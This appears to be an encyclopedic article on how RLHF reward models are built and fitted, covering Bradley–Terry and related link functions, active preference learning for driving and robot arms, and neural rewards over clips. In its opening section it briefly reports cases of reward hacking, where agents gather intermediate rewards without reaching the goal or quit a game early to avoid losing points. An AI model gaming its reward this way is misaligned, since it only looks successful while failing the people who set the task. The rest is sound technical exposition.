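# Functional forms of reward models learned from human feedback in language modelling and robotics

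## What a reward model is and how it is fitted to people's judgements

A reward model is a function that takes a piece of behaviour by an AI system, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number. Engineers fit the function to people's judgements of such behaviour, then train the system to behave in ways that get higher numbers. This training uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was used mostly for control problems at first, and became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

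In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward as a formula, so no raters are involved. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical reward for a simulated figure learning to walk: a bonus for staying up, plus a bonus for moving forward, minus a penalty for effort. Few tasks are this easy to write a formula for. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the formula would be for a household robot or a car in a busy street, and leave the question open. Handwritten rewards also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The same survey collects cases of this problem, usually called reward hacking, in which an agent piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points.

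The difficulty is even clearer with language. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single quick run-through. Most readers will know at once which reply they prefer, but none could write the formula that ranks the two.

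Most reward models start from comparisons, because comparing two finished pieces of behaviour is easier than demonstrating the behaviour or rewarding each action as it happens. A demonstration seldom determines the reward behind it, and it takes someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Rewarding each action takes a great deal of labour, and it is hard to keep the numbers consistent. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, no reward model is needed. Lambert describes preference training as one of three stages in making current language models, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined checkable rewards and learned reward models in the last training stage of its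 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using the learned ones for general requests.

### Policy, return, value and advantage

For example, a robot arm might have to put a cup on a shelf four moves away. The positions of the arm and the cup make up the *state*, and each move is an *action*. Training adjusts the *policy*, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is a *trajectory*, and an unbroken piece of it, such as the second and third moves, is a *segment*.

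Suppose the reward is −1 for every move until the cup stands on the shelf. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards: −4 for the direct route, −6 for a route with one move in the wrong direction and another to undo it. (Engineers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor a little below one. The example leaves it out.) The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the policy can expect from there onwards, so for a perfect policy the starting state has a value of −4. The *advantage* of an action compares the return expected after taking it, $Q(s,a)$, with the value of the state:

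$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A move towards the shelf has a reward of −1 and leaves three moves to go, so $Q = -4$ and the advantage is zero. A move away has the same reward but leaves five moves, so $Q = -6$ and the advantage is −2. No action can have a positive advantage over a perfect policy, because no action does better than the one that policy chooses. A good move can have a positive advantage over a weaker policy, such as one that needs seven moves on average.

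A chatbot roughly fits the same scheme. The state is the user's prompt and the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the language model. A trajectory is a complete answer, and a segment might be one paragraph of it. In most such training, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward model's score for the whole answer, so the return equals that score. The value of an unfinished answer is then its expected final score. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the model writes a wrong date, the wrong date has an advantage of −0.4.

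### The three parts of a functional form

The *functional form* of a reward model consists of three largely independent choices made by its designer. Two teams that choose differently can end up with different reward models, even if they collect the same comparisons and train networks of the same size.

Reward models differ in what they score, which may be a single moment of a robot's run, a clip, a line of a mathematical solution or an entire answer. They also differ in how they compute the score. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a range from weighted sums of features chosen in advance to neural networks that take in images and text. The standard reward model for chatbots, as Lambert describes it, is a language model with one extra layer. That layer takes the list of numbers by which the model represents the text at the last token and turns it into a single number.

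The last matter is the *link function*, the formula that turns scores into the probability of each possible piece of feedback. A score is not a judgement. Raters never report a score of 1.2; they report that they liked the left-hand answer better, and the designer has to suppose something about how the one gives rise to the other. For a comparison of A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual supposition is

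$$P(A \succ B) = F(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\succ$ stands for "preferred to". Kaufmann and colleagues ask two things of $F$: it must rise with the gap, so that the better option wins more often, and $F(x)$ must equal $1 - F(-x)$, so that the chances of A winning and of B winning add up to one. It follows that equal scores give even odds. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 meets both conditions, or very nearly (it stops rising at the ends), and it turns every gap of 1 or more into certainty. That is a strong thing to believe about people.

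The three parts can be chosen independently. A designer can add up the rewards of the steps in each of two robot clips (the clip's partial return) and feed the two sums to $F$, or give each of two chatbot answers a single score and feed those scores to the same $F$.

### From noisy scores to the Bradley–Terry model

The standard derivation of the link function $F$ assumes that a rater has a score for each option but perceives it with some random error. The rater picks the larger of $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, so A wins whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $r_A - r_B$. $F$ is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors, and choosing a link function means choosing a noise distribution. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this "random utility" account in 1927. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*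 (2019) gives its rationale as the "greater consistency in a user's choices when their preferences are stronger".

Thurstone took the errors to be normal. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, their difference is normal with variance $2\sigma^2$, and, as *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) works out, the choice probability is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

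with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit, or Thurstone, model.

Now let the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, a lopsided bell with a long right tail that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from this noise, and the algebra is short. The perceived score of A has density $e^{-(x-r_A)}\exp(-e^{-(x-r_A)})$ at $x$, and the perceived score of B lies below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-r_B)})$. Multiply the two, integrate over all $x$, and substitute $t = e^{-x}$:

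$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\, e^{-(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})\,t}\,dt = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ from here on. The model is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to rank players in tournaments. Elo ratings, still used in chess, are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale, and a gap of 1 in the formula above corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

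The logistic and normal curves give similar probabilities when the gap between two options is small, but very different ones when it is large. If the normal curve is stretched to the same spread as the logistic, a gap of 1 gives the better option a 0.71 chance of winning instead of 0.73. At a gap of 8, the worse option wins about once in 3,000 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 200,000 under the normal curve, so a single careless click on an easy pair disturbs a probit fit far more. Researchers seem to choose between the two mostly on practical grounds. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits the logistic form with a better empirical fit and easier mathematics, while *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* uses the probit because it makes that paper's own calculations exact. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement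 Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) also lists several rarer links, and describes the logistic and the probit as often the most accurate, and the easiest to implement, when the options are close.

The derivation doesn't specify what the noise represents. It may be a slip of the hand or a change of mood from one day to the next. It may also be a private taste that differs from person to person on top of a utility that everyone shares, as in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient*. The formula is the same either way, but the interpretation affects what a probability of 0.73 means. If the noise comes from slips or moods, a single rater would pick A on 73 days out of 100. If it comes from private taste, 73 people in 100 consistently prefer A, and the other 27 prefer B without being mistaken.

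### Fitting the scores

Given a pile of comparisons, engineers choose the parameters of the reward model that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, write $y_w$ for the answer that the rater chose, $y_l$ for the one that lost and $x$ for the prompt. Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising the average, over all $N$ comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

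$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression with score differences as the input. Some papers write the summand as $\log(1+e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)-r_\theta(x,y_w)})$, which Lambert shows is equivalent.

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The table gives the result for these scores, for the same scores with 5 added to each, and for the same scores doubled.

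| Scores of A and B | Gap | Probability of A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 6.2 and 5.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2.4 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine such a constant, however many are collected. If a chatbot's raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, and a score of 3 on one question cannot be meaningfully compared with a 2 on another. Whether the constant matters depends on what is scored. If each step of a run has its own reward and runs vary in length, adding a constant to every step can change which policy is best.

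Doubling the scores does change the loss. If A led by 1, it now leads by 2, so the loss is smaller when the rater picks A and larger when the rater doesn't. The average loss falls only if raters choose A in more than about 81% of such comparisons. In general, if a fraction $q$ of raters choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1 for $q = 0.73$ and 2.2 for $q = 0.9$. Disagreement among raters therefore provides the information about how large a score gap should be. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude, counterintuitively, that a noisy rater can be more informative than a flawless one, because a rater who always picks the better option reveals the order of the options but not the distances between them. With a flawless rater, the loss also has no minimum, since widening a gap always lowers it a little further. Something else, such as a penalty on large parameters,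 has to stop the scores from drifting apart. Passing over the data only once, a common practice that Lambert recommends to prevent overfitting, has a similar effect.

The scale of the scores also depends on how reliable the raters are. Many papers multiply the gap between the scores by a "rationality coefficient" $\beta$, so that $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$. A rater with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better option, while one with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. Comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish a careful rater with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences, because the formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets $\beta$ to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this model as the special case in which the difference between the two scores follows a logistic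 distribution with a scale of one. Estimating $\beta$ separately requires a calibration task for which the experimenter already knows the reward.

The loss measures how well a reward model predicts which option wins a comparison, but engineers then use the model as a target for training a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, because of this mismatch, even a model that fits the comparisons well may lead to worse policies than its accuracy suggests.

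### What the model takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model that it says often fail in practice: a single scalar reward, transitive preferences, probabilities that depend only on the difference in reward, and independence between comparisons. The list omits a fifth assumption, that the preference between two options does not depend on which others are available. This assumption is easy to miss because raters usually see only two options at a time.

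A reward model gives each option one score, so it must trade off accuracy, tone and length at some fixed rate. It also uses the same score for a rater who cares about accuracy and one who cares about tone.

*Independence from other alternatives* means that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever other options are available. With Gumbel noise and more than two options, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{r}$, so the odds between A and B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ and a third option C does not affect them. R. Duncan Luce stated this principle as his axiom of choice. It fails most visibly when two options are nearly identical. Suppose that A and B have equal scores and split the raters evenly, and add an answer that differs from B by one comma. The model now gives each of the three a third of the votes, though a sensible guess is that A would keep its half while B and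 its near-copy divided the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative by Bobu and others that corrects for such similar options and captured human feedback better in Bobu and others' experiments. When raters compare only two options, the assumption still requires A's score to be the same whether A faces B or C, even if the comparison with C reveals a flaw in A that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

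*Transitivity* means that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Any model with one score per option implies it, because numbers have an order. The Bradley–Terry model also determines how often A must beat C, because the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. A result of 75% would contradict the model even though the order is right. Dong and colleagues state this condition using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. They show that for any three answers, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must sum to zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences can run in a circle when a different attribute decides each comparison.

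Taken literally, the assumption about noise is perhaps the least plausible. If only the score gap matters, raters must split in the same proportion over two greetings one point apart as over two forty-line proofs one point apart, although anyone can judge the greetings and hardly anyone will check the proofs. The formula also doesn't account for fatigue, or for a rater whose standards shift after seeing an unusually good answer. Psychologists have also found that people often construct their preferences while answering the question, in which case there was no fixed score to perceive, even with noise.

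People still use the model partly because its gradients have a simple closed form, which matters when the score comes from a network with billions of parameters. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also reports two theoretical results that support it. Jeon and colleagues showed that the exponential form is the maximum-entropy choice for a person who on average comes within a fixed distance of the best option, so it assumes nothing else about the person. Skalse and Abate found that this form is robust to quite a range of wrong assumptions about people, whereas assuming a perfectly optimal person tolerated none. They studied learning rewards from demonstrations, so their result applies to comparisons only by analogy. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation and the score as standing for whatever the raters were attending to in the answers they saw, which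 seems right.

Comparisons can satisfy every assumption above and still teach a reward model the wrong preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who, when not paying full attention, fall back on a default such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. A steady default is transitive, and Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce it without error. The scores then combine the default with the raters' considered judgement, and the default cannot be detected from how well the model fits.

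### Rankings of three or more

Raters sometimes put several answers in order instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all $K$ options, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$ among the options still in play, and the probability of the ranking is the product:

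$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

For scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the top answer comes first with probability 0.67, the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, and the whole order has a probability of 0.49. With only two answers ($K = 2$), the Plackett–Luce formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Many engineers skip the formula and break each ranking into pairs, which is simpler but loses information when raters disagree. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all the raters were indifferent, whereas the full rankings show two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general result that pairs alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Such rankings are not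 sufficient if the model still has one score per answer. In the example, the best such fit puts B slightly above A and C, which tie, and gives each of the two rankings a probability of only 0.17, although each occurs half the time. Myers and colleagues, cited in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore fitted a mixture of several Plackett–Luce models, so that different groups of raters could have different scores.

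## A weighted sum of chosen features fitted to comparisons of driving

A reward model can be as simple as a weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used one to learn how people want a car to drive. The designers wrote down a handful of measurable properties of a stretch of driving, called *features*, and people's comparisons determined only the weight of each feature. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method at greater length.

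Demonstrations would be a poor guide to the weights. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do. Comparisons also let the designer ask about situations that ordinary driving data rarely contains, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

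### Five features and five weights

At each moment $t$, the features form a list of numbers $\phi_t$, and the reward is their weighted sum $w \cdot \phi_t$. The weights are the same at every moment, so the partial return of a clip $\xi$ depends only on the feature totals:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_t w \cdot \phi_t = w \cdot \Phi(\xi), \qquad \Phi(\xi) = \sum_t \phi_t.$$

Two clips with the same feature totals get the same score. One moment of closeness 0.9 to another car counts as much as nine moments of closeness 0.1, although a passenger might remember only the 0.9 moment.

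Sadigh used five features. Two rise steeply as the car nears the edge of the road or the boundary of its lane. The third is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the fourth measures whether the car points along the road. The fifth measures closeness to the other car with a bell-shaped function stretched along that car's heading, so a point five metres behind it counts as closer than a point five metres beside it.

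These formulas limit which preferences the model can represent, whatever answers people give. The squared speed error makes the speed limit the best speed if its weight is negative and the worst if its weight is positive, so no weight can represent a passenger who likes to travel slightly below the limit.

### A distribution over the weights

Instead of settling on one best set of weights, Sadigh and her co-authors kept a probability distribution over all of them. It starts out uniform over the unit ball, which contains every weight vector of length 1 or less. After each comparison, they multiplied the probability of every weight vector by the chance it had given to the rater's answer, using the Bradley–Terry link. If the rater chose A, then

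$$p(w \mid A \succ B) \propto p(w)\,\sigma\big(w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))\big).$$

A smaller example has three features: lane offset, speed error and closeness to another car. Manoeuvre A has the values (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), so it is slow but keeps its distance. Manoeuvre B has the values (0.1, 0.1, 0.7), so it keeps its speed but passes close to the other car. The example allows only two weight vectors, one cautious and one relaxed, which differ only in the weight on closeness.

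| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (−0.5, −0.3, −0.8) | −0.36 | −0.64 | 0.57 |
| Relaxed (−0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | −0.30 | −0.22 | 0.48 |

If the two start out equally likely and the rater picks A, the probability of the cautious weights rises from 0.5 to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.48), or about 0.54. Repeating the question would be slow, because a cautious rater would still pick B 43% of the time. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 would take roughly 180 answers.

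The answer gives so little information because the score gaps are small. If the behaviour in both manoeuvres lasted ten moments instead of one, the totals would be ten times as large. The probabilities of A would become 0.94 and 0.31, and a single answer would move the odds to 75 to 25. Summing features therefore assumes that people judge a longer stretch of the same behaviour more consistently, which may or may not be true.

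Restricting the weights to the unit ball also assumes a limit on how consistent the rater is. Sadigh justifies the restriction by noting that the length of the weight vector does not affect which option a person prefers. But as with any Bradley–Terry scores, the length also determines how consistent the rater is in the model. For the one-moment pair above, no weights in the ball give A a probability higher than 0.69.

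The resulting distribution has no convenient formula, so the method draws samples from it with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their probability. To speed up sampling, Sadigh replaced the logistic factor with $\min(1, e^{w \cdot (\Phi(A)-\Phi(B))})$, which is 1 for weight vectors that agree with the answer and less than 1 for the rest. In the example, this factor gives odds of 52 to 48.

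### Choosing the next pair

Since some questions are so much more useful than others, the method also chooses what to ask. A question consists of a scene, meaning the starting positions and the other car's actions, and two manoeuvres that the rater's car could physically perform in it. The program searches this continuous space for the question that removes the most *volume*, which is the total probability lost in the multiplication step before rescaling. The rater's answer is not known in advance, so the objective counts whichever answer would remove less:

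$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)]\big\}.$$

The expected value of $1 - P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the rater picks B. The method therefore searches for the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Sadigh proves that choosing questions one at a time in this way, with three times as many questions as the best possible plan, removes at least 95% of the volume that the best plan would. The proof leaves out errors from sampling and from the search for a good pair, both of which occur in practice.

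The volume removal objective itself has a flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical manoeuvres maximises it, because nobody can predict which one the user will choose. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at a different pair that is locally optimal. Even then, the user may find the two manoeuvres nearly impossible to tell apart. For example, a robot that might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

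Their remedy is to maximise *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, and $q$ for the answer, it equals

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)].$$

The subtracted term is the rater's own hesitation, the unpredictability that would remain even if the weights were known. The figures below show how much difference subtracting it makes in the driving example, again assuming that the cautious and relaxed weights are equally likely.

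| Pair | Smaller predicted probability | Information gain | Odds after answer "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical manoeuvres | 0.50 | 0 bits | 50 to 50 |
| A and B for one moment | 0.48 | 0.006 bits | 54 to 46 |
| A and B for ten moments | 0.37 | 0.35 bits | 75 to 25 |

Volume removal ranks these pairs in exactly the wrong order. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and that users considered those questions easier. They also let raters answer "about equal", which they modelled by subtracting a threshold $\delta$ from each option's lead in score before applying the logistic function. With $\delta = 1$ and equal scores, each option has a probability of 0.27 and "about equal" has the remaining 0.46. Their program stops asking when no remaining question would yield enough information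 to justify the user's effort in answering it.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Sadigh first tested volume removal on a simulated rater with known weights, measuring the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. One baseline used random scenes and generated each manoeuvre by optimising for a weight vector drawn from the current distribution. The other chose its questions actively, but only from a fixed set of samples. The full method came closer to the true weights than either baseline (t = 122 and t = 35), and after 200 questions its distribution had concentrated near them.

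In a further test, the program could pick any combination of feature differences without finding real manoeuvres to produce them. Choosing from a fixed set then worked as well as searching the continuous space, though active choice still helped. The advantage of the continuous search therefore came from handling the dynamics of cars, and the search is unnecessary when the comparisons need not be real manoeuvres. None of these simulations tests the linear form, because the simulated rater scored manoeuvres with the same five features as the model.

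In the study with people, each participant answered ten questions, which updated a reference distribution that started out the same for everyone. Participants then rated driving produced by the learned weights, by a slightly altered version and by a heavily altered one on a seven-point scale, and they preferred the first. However, most participants had very similar learned weights, so the study does not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, because ten noisy answers can shift a distribution only by a limited amount.

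Ten questions can be useful here because the model has only five weights, and only their ratios affect how it ranks manoeuvres. Ten would be far too few for most reward models. Each answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 candidate sets of weights, which is enough for a coarse but usable estimate. The features also make each answer informative about new scenes. If someone dislikes a close pass on one road, that is evidence about how they weigh closeness on every road.

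Even so, learning from comparisons is slow at the start, when most of the possible weights are still plausible. Palan and colleagues therefore used a few demonstrations to form the initial distribution and comparisons to refine it. Participants in their study spent about 30 minutes training a seven-joint robot arm to reach for a target, and rated the result above that of learning from demonstrations alone. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) also asks which feature mattered to each choice. In its simulations, the extra answers led to faster learning than comparisons alone.

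### When people care about something that is not on the list

Suppose the rater in the example has the cautious weights but also dislikes hard braking, which is not among the model's features. Manoeuvre A keeps its distance by braking hard, which lowers its score with the rater by 0.5. B now leads by 0.22, so the rater picks A only 45% of the time. The model can fit these answers only with the features it has, and the relaxed weights, which predict 48%, fit better than the cautious ones. As answers accumulate, the distribution concentrates on the relaxed weights. A car trained with these weights will pass too close to others even when it could keep its distance without braking hard.

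More data makes this error worse. The distribution covers the weights but not the list of features, so it can become very narrow around the wrong answer. Sadigh acknowledges that a designer may overlook a feature, in which case learning may never arrive at the true reward, and offers a safety check for a car that plans around a human driver. The check assumes that the learned reward is wrong by less than some amount $\delta$ on every trajectory. The driver might then take any action that scores within $2\delta$ of the best one, and engineers can search those actions for one that causes a crash. Comparisons help to estimate $\delta$. If a person prefers A when the learned reward puts B ahead by 0.4, the errors on A and B must differ by more than 0.4. The check guards against a missing feature without identifying it, provided the resulting error stays below $\delta$.

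In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues propose learning the features themselves from comparisons. They argue that hand-designed features can fail to capture what users prefer.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward can fail even with the right features if the true reward is not a weighted sum of them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot playing mini-golf with eight targets of different value. The speed and angle of the shot determine where the ball goes, but no weighted sum of speed and angle can be high at several separate targets and low between them. A linear reward would need extra features, such as the distance to each target.

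They replace the weighted sum with $R(\xi) = f(\Psi(\xi))$, where $\Psi$ is a short list of features and $f$ is an unknown function. Their starting distribution over $f$ is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the rewards of any set of manoeuvres as jointly normal, with strong correlations between similar manoeuvres. In its standard form, the correlation between two manoeuvres is $e^{-\theta d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between their features. With $\theta = 1$, the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. They fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary reference point, because comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. They use the probit link and choose questions by information gain.

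With a Gaussian process, a comparison of two shots changes the reward of similar shots and barely affects the others. The reward can therefore have several separate peaks, but the model generalises less from the same comparisons than a linear one. A linear model fitted to examples of mild closeness makes a firm prediction for a near-collision, while a Gaussian process with no comparisons in that region falls back towards its starting assumption. The calculation also grows with the data, since $N$ comparisons require a $2N \times 2N$ table of covariances, and Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features to keep it manageable. They report that, in simulations and in mini-golf with real users, their method learned nonlinear rewards from less data than the alternatives they tried. The method still depends on a chosen list of features, so it can learn that people prefer moderate speed,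 but it can't learn that they dislike braking if no feature measures braking.

### Learning from a push

Bajcsy and colleagues kept the linear reward and changed the feedback. When a person pushes a robot arm off its planned path, their method treats the push as a correction of the features: the path after the push should have better feature totals than the path before it. In its simplest form, the update is

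$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{pushed}) - \Phi(\text{planned})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The robot can learn during the task, and the person shows a direction for improvement instead of choosing between two finished options.

The assumption is strong, because it is hard to push an arm in a way that changes only one feature. Suppose the planned path has a height above the table of 0.8 and a closeness to a laptop of 0.1. The user pushes the arm down to lower it, which also moves it sideways, and the values become 0.4 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight on height falls by 0.2, as intended, but the weight on closeness to the laptop rises by 0.1, so the robot learns to approach the laptop even though the user was thinking only about height.

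### Neglected features and noiseless answers

Inattention causes similar trouble in demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a user who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The user carefully avoids a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. Distance to the person is on the list of features, but the demonstrations give little reliable information about its weight. They call such a feature *underspecified*.

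The method sorts the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's prediction of what matters for the task. It then builds a new starting distribution that keeps what was learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, is flat for the underspecified ones and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. This change alone makes selection by information gain favour pairs that differ in the underspecified features. The robot also tells the user which features to focus on, and the link function models the answer as depending only on those features.

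In simulation, the new starting distribution did up to 30.8% better than the standard method with few questions. In a study with people, both the distribution and the message significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The assumption about attention may not hold for real people, however. The simulated users ignored every feature that the message left out, but a person told to watch the distance may still reject a path because the mug tilts, and the model would then attribute that choice to distance. The method also needs a feature list that already contains the neglected feature.

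*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models to write the list of features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they produce a few features as computer code, each with a plausible range. The method then draws random feature totals from those ranges to represent imagined trajectories, many of which could never happen, and collects comparisons between them. Sadigh's test suggests why this can work, since sampling did as well as continuous search when the feature differences did not have to come from real manoeuvres.

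For comparisons made by a language model, they offer an alternative to Bradley–Terry in which answers contain no noise. Each answer "A" becomes a hard constraint,

$$w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)) \geq \epsilon,$$

with a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy all of them. The next question is the pair on which the surviving weights disagree most. In the driving example, a single answer "A" would eliminate the relaxed weights altogether, where the logistic link moved the odds to 54 to 46. Noiseless answers can also reveal how much features matter relative to each other, because the designer can vary the trade-off. If a rater accepts 0.3 more speed error to reduce closeness by 0.1, but refuses 0.4, closeness weighs between three and four times as much as speed error.

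However, one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights, and two contradictory answers leave the program without a solution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their approach on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving, comparing how the learned and true rewards ranked 500 trajectories. Their learned rewards matched the true rankings more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly, and at least as closely as rewards learned from real trajectories. The comparisons came from known reward functions or language models, so the results do not show how well the noiseless version would work with human answers.

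## A neural network summed over short clips in simulated robots and Atari games

A neural network can replace the hand-written list of features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used one to train simulated robots and Atari game players from raters' comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Like Sadigh, they added up rewards over time and used the Bradley–Terry link, but they did not have to decide in advance which properties of the behaviour mattered. Their method needed more comparisons than the ten used for Sadigh's car, with hundreds for a robot and thousands for a game. Even so, raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

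### From moments to clips

The network $\hat r$ takes the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ at one moment and returns a number. For the robots it was small, with two layers of 64 units. For the games it was an image network that took the last four screens, which cover about a quarter of a second. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

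An Atari clip had 25 steps. As with Sadigh's feature totals, small differences at each step add up, so under the model, raters answer more reliably about clips than about single moments. Raters could declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

Raters don't report which moment in a clip decided their choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to a moment's reward is $-(1-P)$ for every moment of the chosen clip and $+(1-P)$ for every moment of the rejected one, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Each comparison therefore pushes up the rewards of all moments in the chosen clip by the same amount. If a rater chooses a clip of a hopping robot because of one strong jump, the dull steps before the jump get the same push as the jump itself, and only other comparisons where similar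 steps appear in rejected clips can correct this.

### The loop between policy and raters

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. A program sends raters pairs of clips from the resulting runs, and the reward network trains on the raters' answers. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 in each game, used clips from an untrained policy. After that, the program requested comparisons less often but never stopped, because an improving policy reaches situations that the early clips did not contain.

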